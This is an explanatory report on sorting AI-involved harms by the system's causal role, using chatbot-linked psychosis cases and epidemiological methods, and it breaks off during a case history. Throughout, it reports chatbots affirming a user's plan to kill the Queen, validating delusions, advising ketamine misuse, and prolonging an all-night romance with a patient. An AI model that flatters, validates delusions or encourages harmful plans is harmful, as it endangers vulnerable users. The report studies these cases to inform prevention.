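# Classifying AI-involved harms by the system's causal role

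## Two ways of sorting the same harm

AI systems can be involved in many kinds of harm. For example, someone might use a cloned voice on the phone to persuade a pensioner to empty a bank account, or a chatbot might repeatedly agree with a person who is losing touch with reality. Researchers sort such events into classes. A harm taxonomy is a set of these classes, with rules for deciding which events belong in each.

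Most harm taxonomies use *content categories*, classes based on what the harm or harmful output is about, such as self-harm, fraud or discrimination. A taxonomy can instead sort harms by *causal role*, meaning how the AI system contributed. The system may have triggered the harm, made an existing danger worse, helped to build a harmful plan, or done very little beyond being the subject of someone's harmful belief. In psychiatry, three authors proposed a causal-role scheme for people who become psychotic while using chatbots.

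### Incidents, and why anyone sorts them

Both methods usually sort *AI incidents*. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI harms, collects news stories, court filings and official notices and groups them by event. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. To be implicated, the system must have played an important part in the chain of events, but it need not be the only or main cause. An entry in the archive is not a finding that the developer broke the law. A voice-cloning scam that a bank employee stops at the last moment counts as near harm. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because the safeguard worked. If researchers show that a class of models is open to attack but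 nobody has yet attacked one, the editors record an "issue" instead of an incident.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*). The listed harms are injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The word "indirectly" matters because it includes harms to which a chatbot contributed only by agreeing with someone.

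The case for keeping such records draws on aviation. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* credits much of the improvement in commercial flight safety to a shared, systematically analysed archive of past accidents and incidents. An unsorted archive is hard to use that way, and sorting has at least three purposes.

One use of classification is to count incidents by type. In a snapshot of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which applies several taxonomies to the database, 35% of incidents fell under malicious actors and 22% under failures and limitations of AI systems. Within the malicious-actor group, 329 of 426 incidents were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, a count that a consumer-protection agency can use.

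Classification can also help work out who is responsible. Records in the AI Incident Database name the alleged developer, the alleged deployer (whoever put the system to use in that setting) and the parties who suffered the harm, so readers can see which companies or kinds of user appear repeatedly.

The rest of the argument depends on the remaining job, choosing remedies. *Adding structure to AI Harm*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, presents its harm framework as a way to make monitoring comparable and to direct resources to where prevention is most needed. Perset and colleagues likewise want governments to learn from harms elsewhere and stop similar incidents from happening again. But incidents that are similar in their victims and damage can have come about in quite different ways.

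### Sorting by content

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), produced by a group centred on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the largest content taxonomy for AI. The group started from the problem that people use one word for different dangers and different words for the same one. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. The group gathered 74 existing frameworks, extracted 1,725 risks from them and sorted most of these into seven domains with 24 subdomains. The following examples show four of the domains, each with one of its subdomains.

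| Domain | A subdomain | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | Unequal treatment of people or groups, often by race or gender |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information | Incorrect output that leaves users with false beliefs |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Impersonating a trusted person for money, blackmail, humiliating sexual imagery |
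| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use | Treating a system as a person, depending on it emotionally, trusting it in a medical emergency |

The other domains cover privacy and security, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems themselves. One risk may belong to several domains. The domains aren't sorted purely by content, since "malicious actors" refers to who causes the harm. Slattery and colleagues also keep a separate set of causal labels. They suggest that developers use the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews and that auditors build their protocols around the seven domains.

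Two records in the AI Incident Database show what a single category can hold. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, climbed the walls of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, meaning to kill Queen Elizabeth II in revenge for a 1919 massacre in British India. According to *Incident 569*, a chatbot on the companion app Replika had affirmed the plan. A court later sentenced Chail to nine years in prison. *Incident 1106* gathers reports about several chatbot users from the spring of 2025. One of them, Eugene Torres, reportedly followed ChatGPT's advice to misuse ketamine and cut himself off from people. Police reportedly killed another, Alexander Taylor, after he asked ChatGPT to reconnect him with an AI entity.

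Both records have the same machine-assigned subdomain from the MIT list, "overreliance and unsafe use." The label is defensible, since all of these people trusted a chatbot in a way that went badly. But it groups a plot against a head of state with a man's search for a lost companion, so anyone looking for a fix will have to go back to the case files.

### Sorting by role

Psychiatrists faced the same difficulty with "AI psychosis", which journalists began to write about in 2025. The term is a media label, not a formal diagnosis. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that often involves delusions, or fixed false beliefs. The computer scientist Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux, who has lived with schizophrenia, and the psychiatrist John Torous responded to the term in a 2026 paper in *The Lancet Digital Health*, *Beyond artificial intelligence psychosis*.

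The paper's abstract, which the Division of Digital Psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston reproduces, opens with four cases that the press had grouped together: the Windsor Castle intruder; a father whose question about pi led to more than 300 hours of conversation and a delusion about formulas that could alter reality; an Australian woman whose early psychotic symptoms worsened when a chatbot validated them; and a Florida man whose grief at losing his ChatGPT persona ended in a fatal encounter with police. The abstract argues that these are distinct phenomena that call for different clinical and technical responses.

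Torous, a clinician who specialises in psychosis, told the Harvard Gazette in *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* that he had expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but it did not come. He objects that people apply the label whenever AI is involved at all, which makes the phenomenon harder to understand and makes it harder to hear the stories of those for whom AI-induced psychosis may be real.

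So the three authors sort by what the system did in relation to the illness. They distinguish four roles, for which this report uses plainer and somewhat broader names.

| Name used here | Flathers, Roux and Torous's name | Their definition | Broader sense used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Catalyst | The system precipitates new symptoms in a previously healthy person | The AI sets off a harm in someone with no prior history of it |
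| Amplifier | Amplifier | The system worsens psychiatric symptoms that already existed | The AI worsens a condition, belief or danger that was already there |
| Co-creator | Coauthor | The system takes part in developing a harmful narrative | The AI supplies part of the harmful narrative, plan or product over repeated exchanges |
| Target of belief | Object | The system becomes the focus of delusional beliefs | The AI is what a harmful belief is about, whatever it did |

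The abstract and the *Gazette* interview define the roles slightly differently, which affects which cases count. In the abstract, an amplifier only has to worsen existing symptoms, whereas in the *Gazette* it acts on patients with a documented history of psychosis or delusions. Someone in the first weeks of an illness that no doctor has yet recorded would fit the abstract's definition but not the interview's. For the coauthor role, the *Gazette* adds that the evolving story encourages the user to take risky actions, which the abstract doesn't require.

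The abstract lists its four cases without assigning them to roles. Torous places the Windsor Castle case under coauthor, because court records showed a chatbot reinforcing Chail's claim to be an assassin and helping to turn his plan into action. The Australian woman appears to be the patient whom McLennan (2025) calls Jodie in *AI chatbots accused of encouraging teen suicide as experts sound alarm*. Jodie distinguished between trigger and amplifier without using those terms. She would not say that ChatGPT had induced her psychosis, but said "it definitely enabled some of my more harmful delusions."

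The father with the question about pi is harder to classify. The details match Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman whom Fortune (2025) describes as having no previous history of mental illness. The OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025) gives the same account and places the 300 hours within 21 days. On those facts he looks like a trigger case, but that label is provisional. Torous warns against concluding much from media reports, which may leave out a family history of schizophrenia or other medical context. He also considers the trigger role very hard to prove.

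### Three patients in one category

In the interview, Torous explains the roles using three imaginary patients, because real files are so incomplete and he can stipulate the facts about imaginary ones.

Suppose a person developing schizophrenia becomes highly suspicious and begins to say that a chatbot has supernatural powers. The chatbot is the target of the belief, though it may have done nothing unusual and the illness had already begun. In a second case, a patient is managing an established mental illness well until a chatbot keeps them awake all night with a fake romance. The patient sleeps less and loses touch with friends. Here the chatbot is an amplifier. If a person who was unlikely to fall ill starts using a chatbot and then shows signs of psychosis, the chatbot would be a trigger.

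These people are hard to tell apart using a content taxonomy. The harm type on the OECD's reporting form would be "psychological" in every case. A coder using the MIT list could reasonably put all of them under overreliance and unsafe use, since that subdomain covers both treating a system as a person and becoming emotionally dependent on it.

Torous expects that the person developing schizophrenia would probably still be ill without the chatbot. He leaves the question open for the other two patients, though his descriptions suggest an answer. The patient with the night-time romance would likely benefit from losing the chatbot, because the lost sleep and the isolation both come from using it. The underlying diagnosis would remain, however, and a relapse that had already begun might continue after its cause was removed.

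The previously healthy person would, by stipulation, have stayed well without the chatbot, so never using it would have prevented the whole illness. But the example doesn't establish that stopping after symptoms appear would cure it. A company deciding how to build its product is mostly concerned with prevention, while a psychiatrist treating a patient has to ask what stopping would do now. Knowing that the chatbot triggered the illness is therefore much more useful to the company than to the psychiatrist.

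It also affects which users a safeguard can protect. A company could, in principle, offer extra protection to users who disclose a psychiatric history, and that might have helped the patient in the romance case. It would not help the healthy user, who has no history to disclose.

In *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of how chatbots might feed delusions, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) also argue that trigger and amplifier cases probably differ in their course and in the treatment they need. They relate amplifier cases to the known thinking biases of psychosis, such as jumping to conclusions on little evidence, but find trigger cases more comparable to the way ordinary people drift into conspiracy beliefs or cults. They are reasoning from mechanism, and they acknowledge that no reported case has established that an AI interaction caused a delusion. The roles are clear in Torous's examples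 because Torous specified what would have happened to the patients without the chatbot, which clinicians cannot observe in real patients.

### One role, two kinds of content

The comparison can also be reversed. Suppose a lettings agent has for years quietly passed over applicants with foreign surnames. The agency trains a screening model on those decisions, and the model now passes over such applicants across four hundred flats, where the agent did so across forty. Suppose, separately, that a retired teacher gets a call from a man who says he works for her bank. She half believes him and asks a chatbot whether his story is plausible. It says yes, and she transfers her savings.

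Both cases are invented, and neither involves psychosis, the only field for which Flathers, Roux and Torous proposed their roles. In the broader sense, though, the AI is an amplifier in both. The agent's prejudice and the caller's fraud came before the AI, and some of the harm would have remained without it, since the agent would still have rejected applicants for forty flats and the teacher might have paid anyway.

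Sorted by content, the two events have almost nothing in common. One is discrimination and the other is fraud, so they involve different laws and victims, and probably different officials reading the complaint. The repairs would differ too. The agency needs to have the model's decisions tested for bias and stop training it on the agent's habits. The chatbot's developer needs to make it less likely to tell users that a stranger on the telephone can be trusted. The label "amplifier" correctly suggests that removing the AI would reduce the harm without ending it, but the label alone isn't enough to identify either repair.

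The same gap appears in a single case. A safety engineer at a chatbot company could file the transcripts of the all-night romance under "overreliance" or "amplifier". Both labels would be accurate, but which would help the engineer decide what to change?

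## How epidemiology separates one cause from another

Whichever label the engineer chose, the relapse had several causes, including the illness, the chatbot and the lost sleep. Epidemiologists, who study how disease arises in populations, routinely deal with multiple causes because very few diseases have only one. They have ways to describe how causes combine and to estimate the effect of removing one.

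### Causes that work in sets

Early definitions of cause in epidemiology considered one cause at a time. The earliest that Pearce and Vandenbroucke know of (*Educational note*, 2020) is from 1957, when Abraham Lilienfeld called a factor a cause of a disease if less exposure to it means less of the disease. In 1976, Kenneth Rothman proposed the more general sufficient-component cause model, in which causes act together.

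In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) introduce the idea with a light switch. People think of the switch as the cause of the light because it is the last thing to change and the light follows at once. But flipping it does nothing if a storm has brought down the power lines or the bulb has burned out. The wiring is also a cause, but people forget about it because it was already there.

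In this model, a cause of a particular case of disease is an earlier event, condition or characteristic without which, other things being equal, that case would not have happened or would have happened later. A sufficient cause is a set of these that makes the disease inevitable and contains nothing superfluous. Each member of the set is called a component cause, and removing any one of them stops the set from producing the disease.

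Epidemiologists usually draw a sufficient cause as a pie with the component causes as slices, and most diseases have several sufficient causes. Suppose one pie consists of A, B and C, and another of A, D and E. B is neither necessary nor sufficient for the disease, but blocking it prevents every case that would have come from the first pie, though none from the second. Most known causes of disease are like this. Smoking causes lung cancer, but only in people who are susceptible to its effects, and some people who never smoked get it too.

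Removing a component of the first pie always prevents the case as it actually happened, but it may only postpone the disease, because the same person may complete the second pie a year later.

Rothman and Greenland's fullest example is a broken hip. A head injury permanently damages someone's balance. Many years later, that person walks along an icy path in a strong wind, falls and breaks a hip. Their shoes, their body weight and the lack of a handrail may also have contributed. Few people would call the missing handrail "the cause" of the fracture, but it may be the easiest factor to fix, and someone can install one without knowing about the head injury.

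A chatbot can be a slice too. In the all-night romance, the illness and the chatbot could belong to one pie, in which case the relapse needed both. Researchers who use counterfactuals would ask what would have happened to this patient without the chatbot. Researchers who use pies start from the relapse and ask which combinations could have produced it. *Unraveling Causality* distinguishes these questions as "what if?" and "why does it happen?" A company planning a change to its product is asking the first, and an engineer reading transcripts after the event is mostly asking the second.

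### Why the shares add up to more than 100%

The shares of a harm due to the AI and to the person's illness don't have to add up to 100%. *The causal pie model* illustrates this with the lights in a house, which need a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source. If any of the five is missing, the house is dark, so each is 100% responsible and the total is 500%.

Rothman and Greenland use hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer to show that the shares of cases attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%. Per 100,000 people each year, there is 1 case among people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke, and 12 among those who do both. If the people in the last group had not smoked, they would have had 3 cases instead of 12, so smoking accounts for 75% of their cancers. If they had not drunk, they would have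 had 4, so alcohol accounts for 67%. The total is 142% because some of these cancers needed both exposures and are counted in both shares.

Even experts have wrongly assumed that the shares of a disease due to different causes can't add up to more than 100%. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed in an unpublished paper that as much as 40% of cancer was due to exposures at work. Some critics replied by adding up the shares for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and pointing out that much less than 40% was left over. The estimate may well have been too high, but Rothman and Greenland call this rebuttal fallacious because it assumes that every case has only one cause. A case with several causes counts toward the share of each, so the sum of the shares has "no upper limit."

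They also describe two farmers whose chickens may develop yellow shanks, a trait that requires both certain genes and a diet of yellow corn. The first farmer feeds yellow corn to several strains and only one develops yellow shanks, so this farmer thinks the trait is genetic. The second farmer keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white corn, so this farmer thinks the trait comes from the diet. Each farmer has noticed the cause that varies on that farm.

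People who investigate chatbots could easily end up like the farmers. A chatbot company sees only people who use chatbots, so when it compares users who became ill with users who did not, it will tend to find differences between the people, such as a psychiatric history. A psychiatrist on a schizophrenia ward sees patients who all have the illness, only some of whom talk to chatbots, so the chatbot will stand out, and the company and the psychiatrist could both be right about the same patients.

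### What came before, what set it off and what keeps it going

Clinicians often sort causes by when they act. A predisposing factor makes someone vulnerable, perhaps from birth. A precipitating factor sets off the illness, and a perpetuating factor keeps it going. In the broken hip example, the head injury predisposed the person to fall and the ice precipitated the fall. If the patient then spends so long in bed that the leg muscles waste away, the bed rest perpetuates the disability.

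A precipitating factor is no more a cause than a predisposing one. Rothman and Greenland count the head injury and the ice as interacting, even though they were years apart, because the fracture needed both. The ice gets more attention only because it came last, as the light switch does.

Perpetuating factors are harder to fit into the model. In Rothman's scheme the disease begins when the last slice of the pie is in place, so nothing that happens afterwards can be part of that pie. A perpetuating factor needs a separate pie for a different outcome, such as "still ill after six months." *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) addresses a similar difficulty with severity. It counts an exposure as a cause of someone's illness if the exposure made the illness start earlier, which leaves out exposures that only made the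 illness worse. It suggests treating each degree of severity as a separate outcome and measuring when the patient reaches it.

That suggestion is useful for the amplifier role. In the case of Jodie, the Australian patient, the better question is whether her illness would have become as severe, or become severe as soon, without ChatGPT. If an investigator instead asked her whether ChatGPT caused her psychosis, she would not say yes, and the investigator might close the case.

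In clinical terms, a trigger is a precipitating factor in someone with no history of the harm. The person's causal pie will also include other causes, such as susceptibilities that nobody had noticed. An amplifier may precipitate a relapse, perpetuate an episode already under way, or do both. Stopping chatbot use partway through an episode should help only if the chatbot is perpetuating the episode.

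### Comparing people with themselves

To find out whether something precipitates an illness, researchers might compare people who were exposed to it with people who were not. With chatbots, this comparison can easily mislead, because heavy users may be lonelier than other people, sleep worse, or already be ill, and any of these could explain a difference in risk.

The case-crossover design, which Malcolm Maclure introduced in 1991, avoids much of this by comparing each person with the same person at another time. In *Should We Use a Case-Crossover Design?*, Maclure and Mittleman (2000) recall that in 1988 their group wanted to know why heart attacks are most common in the morning but could not find a fair comparison group. Healthy volunteers would be more likely to refuse an interview on a stressful day, and patients with other emergencies would have had triggers of their own. They eventually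 realised that the best match for a heart-attack patient was that patient at the same hour on the day before.

In the simplest form of the study, researchers find people who had the event and record whether each person was exposed in a short window just before it and in a matching earlier window. They then compare the number of people exposed only in the later window with the number exposed only in the earlier one. In a study of injuries in Missouri, 30 people had drunk alcohol on the day of the injury but not on the day before, and 12 had drunk on the day before but not on the day of the injury. Dividing 30 by 12 gives 2.5, an estimate of how many times higher the risk of injury was after drinking. The calculation leaves out people who drank on both days or on neither.

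Anything that stays constant about a person, such as genes, temperament or a long-standing diagnosis, cancels out, whether or not the researchers know about it. The design therefore suits precipitating causes but can't detect predisposing ones. Maclure and Mittleman say it works best when the exposure comes and goes, its effect on risk is immediate and brief, and the outcome is abrupt. Its best-known use, a 1997 study of telephone calls in cars and collisions, meets all these conditions.

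A chatbot study could fit some of them. The company's logs would show when each conversation took place, which helps because this design is unreliable when it depends on memory or guesswork. In one set of data on alcohol and heart attacks, the researchers had to assume how regularly the patients usually drank. Drinking appeared to halve the risk over the next 24 hours (a relative risk of 0.48) if they assumed strict regularity, but nearly to double it (1.88) if they assumed that drinking days fell at random.

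Dating the outcome is a bigger problem. A suicide attempt or an emergency admission has a date, but psychosis usually develops gradually. Researchers can widen the time windows they compare to allow for a slow onset. One researcher studying a viral fever among soldiers in Korea compared exposures 7 to 34 days before hospital admission with those 35 to 60 days before. But over several weeks, a person's life can change in many ways besides chatbot use, and the design no longer cancels out those changes.

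It also does not protect against reversed cause and effect. *An Association between Initiation of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors and Suicide* used Swedish national registers to study whether starting a common type of antidepressant can trigger suicide, and found an association. But doctors tend to prescribe antidepressants when a patient is getting worse, which itself raises the risk of suicide. Similarly, a person who is becoming psychotic may stop sleeping and talk to a chatbot all night. The surge in use would then appear in the logs just before the hospital admission, as an early symptom of the psychosis.

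In this kind of study, people whose exposure never changes add nothing to the estimate. Someone who has talked to a companion app every evening for three years would not affect the result, however much harm the app has done. Allan Brooks, the Canadian businessman, could contribute because his use must have risen steeply.

A correct finding can also have little practical importance. Maclure and Mittleman's group found that the risk of a heart attack doubles in the two hours after sex, but for people who have sex once a week, this raises their annual risk by only about 1%. Even that may be too high if another trigger, such as climbing stairs, would have caused the same heart attacks a few days later. The study design cannot distinguish heart attacks that sex brought forward from those that would not otherwise have happened.

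The method occasionally works for one person. Maclure's father had repeated fainting fits, and after his death his widow wondered whether she should have protected him from stress. Her diaries recorded 33 episodes over three years. The researchers compared the day before each episode with the day two weeks before that, looking for visitors, trips out of town, restaurant meals and unusual exertion. They found no pattern, which relieved her. A similar study would be possible for a patient with many relapses and a complete chat history. For a patient with only one relapse, clinicians instead use causality scales, which are checklists for judging a single case.

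Maclure and Mittleman use the word "trigger" differently from Flathers, Roux and Torous. They mean any cause closer to the event than most of the others under study. Their triggers for a car crash include a distracting thought half a second before impact, a drink an hour before the drive, and the death of the driver's husband three days earlier. They do not require the person to have been healthy beforehand. A case-crossover study might therefore show convincingly, from the timing, that nights with a chatbot set off relapses in people who have had schizophrenia for ten years. In the four-role scheme the chatbot would still be an amplifier, because the choice between trigger and amplifier depends on the person's medical history.

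### When two causes need each other

Suppose that some people are vulnerable to psychosis and that some people use chatbots heavily. Four groups result, and for each the researchers estimate the risk of a psychotic episode over a year. Write R for the risk, with a first digit that is 1 if the person is vulnerable and a second that is 1 if the person is a heavy user. R11 is then the risk for vulnerable heavy users, and R00 is the risk for people with neither factor. The additive interaction, which *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* also calls the interaction contrast, is

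R11 − R10 − R01 + R00.

The same formula can be written as (R11 − R10) − (R01 − R00), which is the extra risk that heavy use brings to vulnerable people minus the extra risk it brings to everyone else. If heavy use adds the same amount of risk to both groups, the interaction is zero.

Here is an invented example, in cases per 1,000 people.

| | No heavy chatbot use | Heavy chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
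| Not vulnerable | 1 | 1.5 |
| Vulnerable | 10 | 40 |

The interaction is 40 − 10 − 1.5 + 1 = 29.5. Of the 40 cases per 1,000 among vulnerable heavy users, 1 would occur with neither factor, vulnerability alone adds 9, heavy use alone adds 0.5, and the other 29.5 occur only when the two are combined.

Heavy use accounts for 75% of the risk in that last group, because without it the risk would fall from 40 to 10. Vulnerability accounts for 96%, because without it the risk would fall from 40 to 1.5. Both calculations are correct, so a lawyer for the chatbot company could cite the 96% and a lawyer for the patients could cite the 75%.

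If 2% of a population of 100,000 are vulnerable, and 10% of both vulnerable and other people are heavy users, there are 200 vulnerable heavy users and 9,800 other heavy users. At these risks, ending heavy use would prevent about 6 cases in the first group (30 per 1,000) and about 5 in the second (0.5 per 1,000).

A vulnerable heavy user gains 60 times as much from stopping as a heavy user who isn't vulnerable, but the two groups have nearly the same number of preventable cases because the second is so much larger. If a safeguard could reach every vulnerable user and nobody else, it would miss almost half of the preventable cases. A safeguard for all heavy users would prevent those too, but it would restrict 9,800 people who aren't vulnerable to spare 5 of them an episode. About 118 of the original 129 cases would still remain, most of them in people who are neither vulnerable nor heavy users.

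The additive scale is the right one for this kind of decision. Epidemiologists often use logistic regression or similar models, which test whether risks multiply. Suppose the bottom right figure in the table were 15 instead of 40. Heavy use would then multiply the risk by 1.5 in both groups, and a multiplicative model would show no interaction. But stopping heavy use would prevent 5 cases per 1,000 vulnerable users and only 0.5 per 1,000 others, so it would still make sense to help vulnerable users first. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction* makes the same case for the additive scale when doctors have to decide whom to treat.

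The example also illustrates Rothman and Greenland's warning that the strength of a cause depends on how common its partner causes are. With 2% of people vulnerable, heavy users as a whole have 1.9 times the risk of other people. If 10% were vulnerable and every risk in the table stayed the same, the figure would be 2.8, even though the chatbot's effect on each person would be unchanged. Two competent studies in different countries could therefore produce different estimates of how dangerous the same product is.

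*On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) illustrates interaction with asbestos and smoking. In its example, the two exposures together produce 35 lung cancers per 1,000 people, while adding up their separate effects would predict 14. The surplus of 21 indicates that some cases needed both exposures, but it does not show how the exposures work in the body. They need not even overlap in time, since a person might smoke at 20 and work with asbestos at 50.

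An interaction of zero does not rule out that two factors act together to cause illness in some people. Pearce and Greenland imagine a study of two people. One falls ill if exposed to either factor, and the other only if exposed to both. Either factor alone therefore gives a risk of 50%, and the two together give 100%. The risks add exactly, so the interaction is zero, although the second person's illness depends on the combination. Studies of the usual size also often have too few participants to detect a departure from additivity.

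### Which of the cases did it cause?

In the example, 8 of the 200 vulnerable heavy users have an episode, and 2 would have had one even without the heavy use. Greenland and Robins showed why these numbers don't imply that the chatbot caused 6 of the episodes and had nothing to do with the other 2.

In one hypothetical example, a nuclear weapons test exposes a group of soldiers to radiation. Over the next 20 years 24 of them develop leukaemia, when researchers would have expected 18 without the radiation. The excess is 6 cases, a quarter of the total. The radiation may have caused mutations in six men and not affected the others. Or it may have given every man the leukaemia risk of someone five years older. In that case all 24 men fell ill earlier than they would have done, so the radiation harmed every one of them, although 18 would still have had leukaemia by the end of the 20 years. The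 data would be the same in both cases, and a larger study would only measure the excess more precisely. To choose between the explanations, researchers need to know how radiation causes leukaemia.

Greenland and Robins distinguish *excess cases*, which would not have occurred in a given period without the exposure, from *etiologic cases*, in which the exposure played a causal part. In one of their examples, a machine gun kills a soldier ten seconds before a shell lands in his trench. The bullet caused his death even if the shell would have killed him anyway, so his death can be an etiologic case without being an excess case. Since every excess case is also etiologic, the number of excess cases is only a minimum for the number of etiologic cases.

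Among the eight vulnerable users, heavy use caused at least six of the episodes, and possibly all eight if it brought the other two forward. The figures don't show which six. A psychiatrist could tell one of these patients only that the chance the chatbot contributed is at least 75%, assuming that the patient is typical of the group and that heavy use never prevents an episode. The second assumption could easily be wrong. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* includes a pie in which one slice is the absence of the exposure. If chatbots kept two lonely people well and made eight others ill, the excess would still be six.

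For heavy users who are not vulnerable, the minimum is much lower. Heavy use raises their risk from 1 to 1.5 per 1,000, so one case in three is excess. In this example, a given episode is easier to blame on the chatbot when the patient was already vulnerable than when the patient had been healthy. The numbers are invented, and real ones could go the other way. But when an exposure adds only a little to a small background risk, even perfect group data leave most individual cases in doubt, which may be one reason Torous finds the trigger role so hard to prove.

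Courts and patients want to know what caused an individual case. Greenland and Robins warn that legal rules treating the excess share as the probability of causation are biased against the claimant. The uncertainty matters less for prevention, because a company that ended heavy use would prevent the six episodes even without knowing which users would have had them.

### From causes to places to intervene

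Once researchers know which causes combined to produce a harm, the choice of which to remove depends on how easily each can be changed, not only on how strong it is or how late it acted. Maclure and Mittleman point out that sudden fog on a busy motorway is very likely to lead to a crash, but nobody can do anything about fog. A traffic signal's faulty yellow light seldom leads to a crash but is simple to repair. A driver's taste for risk may be behind many crashes and is notoriously hard to change, so Maclure and Mittleman think effort may be better spent on fixing confusing junctions.

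Injury researchers have a standard tool for this choice, which William Haddon developed in the 1960s. He believed that a science of injury had to classify events by cause instead of by description. In a 1970 text reproduced by the Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine (AAAM, 2021), Haddon credited earlier researchers with showing that the human body could survive most of the impacts then killing people on the roads if it was "properly packaged." He argued that preventing crashes mattered but was far too narrow a way to prevent deaths.

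The Haddon matrix is a grid whose rows are the periods before, during and after the event. Its columns are the person, the agent that does the damage (in a crash, the vehicle) and the environment, which many versions split into physical and social. *A life course approach to injury prevention* fills in the grid for car crashes. Before the crash, the factors are speeding and the driver's skill (person), the brakes (vehicle), and speed limits and licensing rules (environment). During the crash, it matters whether the car has seat belts and airbags and whether the occupants are wearing the belts. Afterwards, it matters how soon an ambulance arrives.

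*A Systematic Analytic Approach to Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Planning* applies the four-column version to disease and recommends choosing the most feasible or influential measures for each of the 12 cells. *Systematic Review of Traumatic Brain Injuries in Baseball and Softball* also treats each cell as a separate place to look for a remedy. Many of the remedies don't address the original cause; a seat belt, for example, doesn't prevent a crash.

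The CDC cites an estimate that US federal vehicle safety standards based on Haddon's approach saved 328,551 lives between 1960 and 2002. The estimate measures the effect of the standards, not of the grid, which is only a way of organising a search. But it shows that changing the vehicle can save many lives when drivers are hard to change.

A matrix for the all-night romance might look like this, with a few plausible details added.

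| | Patient | Chatbot | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Has an established mental illness | Offers a romantic persona to anyone who asks | Clinicians don't ask about chatbot use |
| During | Stays up all night and loses sleep | Keeps replying and never suggests stopping | Friends hear less and less |
| After | Goes back to the chatbot while unwell | Remembers the romance and resumes it | The care team is slow to notice the relapse |

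The illness in the top left cell may be the largest cause of the relapse, but it is the one nobody can remove. The engineer can work on the causes in the middle column, for example by having the chatbot suggest a break after several hours or stop playing a lover to someone who says they haven't slept. From the label "amplifier", the engineer would have known to look in that column, but not whether to change the persona, the endless replies or the memory, which each need a different change to the product.

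The right-hand column is for other people to act on. A clinic, for example, could ask the patient about chatbots at the next appointment, whether or not anyone establishes that the romance caused the relapse.

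## AI as trigger and AI as amplifier

The clinic can ask that question without knowing what part the romance played in the relapse. A researcher who wants to label the case needs to know what state the patient was in before using the chatbot and what would have happened without it. Both facts are needed to tell a trigger from an amplifier, since the conversations could be word for word the same in either case.

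### What each label requires

To call an AI system a trigger, an investigator has to show that the person had no history of the harm, that it began after they started using the system, and that they would otherwise have stayed well, at least for a time. To call the system an amplifier, the investigator needs to know how severe the existing condition was before the person used it, and needs some reason to think that without the AI the condition would have been milder, ended sooner or come back later.

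Definitions of "no history" also vary. The abstract by Flathers, Roux and Torous describes a catalyst as acting on a previously healthy person, but in the Harvard Gazette interview Torous requires only that the person had no previous psychotic illness. Someone with years of depression who becomes psychotic for the first time fits the interview's definition but not the abstract's.

News reports rarely contain enough information to support either label. Journalists usually hear about a case after the crisis, from the patient or the family, and they may see the chat log but seldom the medical file. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) lists what a careful psychiatric history might find in people the media describe as previously well, including undiagnosed mood disorders, recent trauma, lost sleep, use of cannabis or prescription stimulants, relatives with psychosis and beliefs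 about the paranormal. News reports also start from cases in which somebody noticed chatbot use, so they leave out people who fell ill in the same way without a chatbot and people who had similar conversations and stayed well.

In *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Tong, Gong and Yao (2026) think the published cases are probably a mix of psychotic illnesses in which AI is only a theme, psychoses that AI-related stress triggered in vulnerable people, strongly held ideas that never amounted to psychosis, and mood disorders with AI-related content. They conclude that these can't be reliably distinguished using existing reports.

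How often a prior psychiatric history is found also depends on the source of that history. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 survey responses about mental health harms linked to chatbots. Only 32.4% mentioned a previous mental illness, and 5.9% mentioned psychosis. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) reviewed hospital records and found 28 patients whose psychosis had apparently worsened with chatbot use. Of these, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital before.

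The survey suggests that chatbots mostly harm people who were well, though respondents may not know about or mention an earlier illness. The hospital records suggest the opposite, but the hospital team searched only the records of people who had received mental health care.

### The case of Ms A

Pierre and colleagues, psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, had the medical history and chat logs of one patient, whom they call Ms A. She was 26, worked in medicine and understood how language models work. She had depression, an anxiety disorder and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took venlafaxine (an antidepressant) and methylphenidate (a stimulant). She had never had psychosis or mania. Her family history included anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder.

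After a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call, she began using GPT-4o, a standard ChatGPT model at the time. She asked it some mundane questions, but she also asked about her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier. She wondered whether he had created a digital copy of himself that she was "supposed to find."

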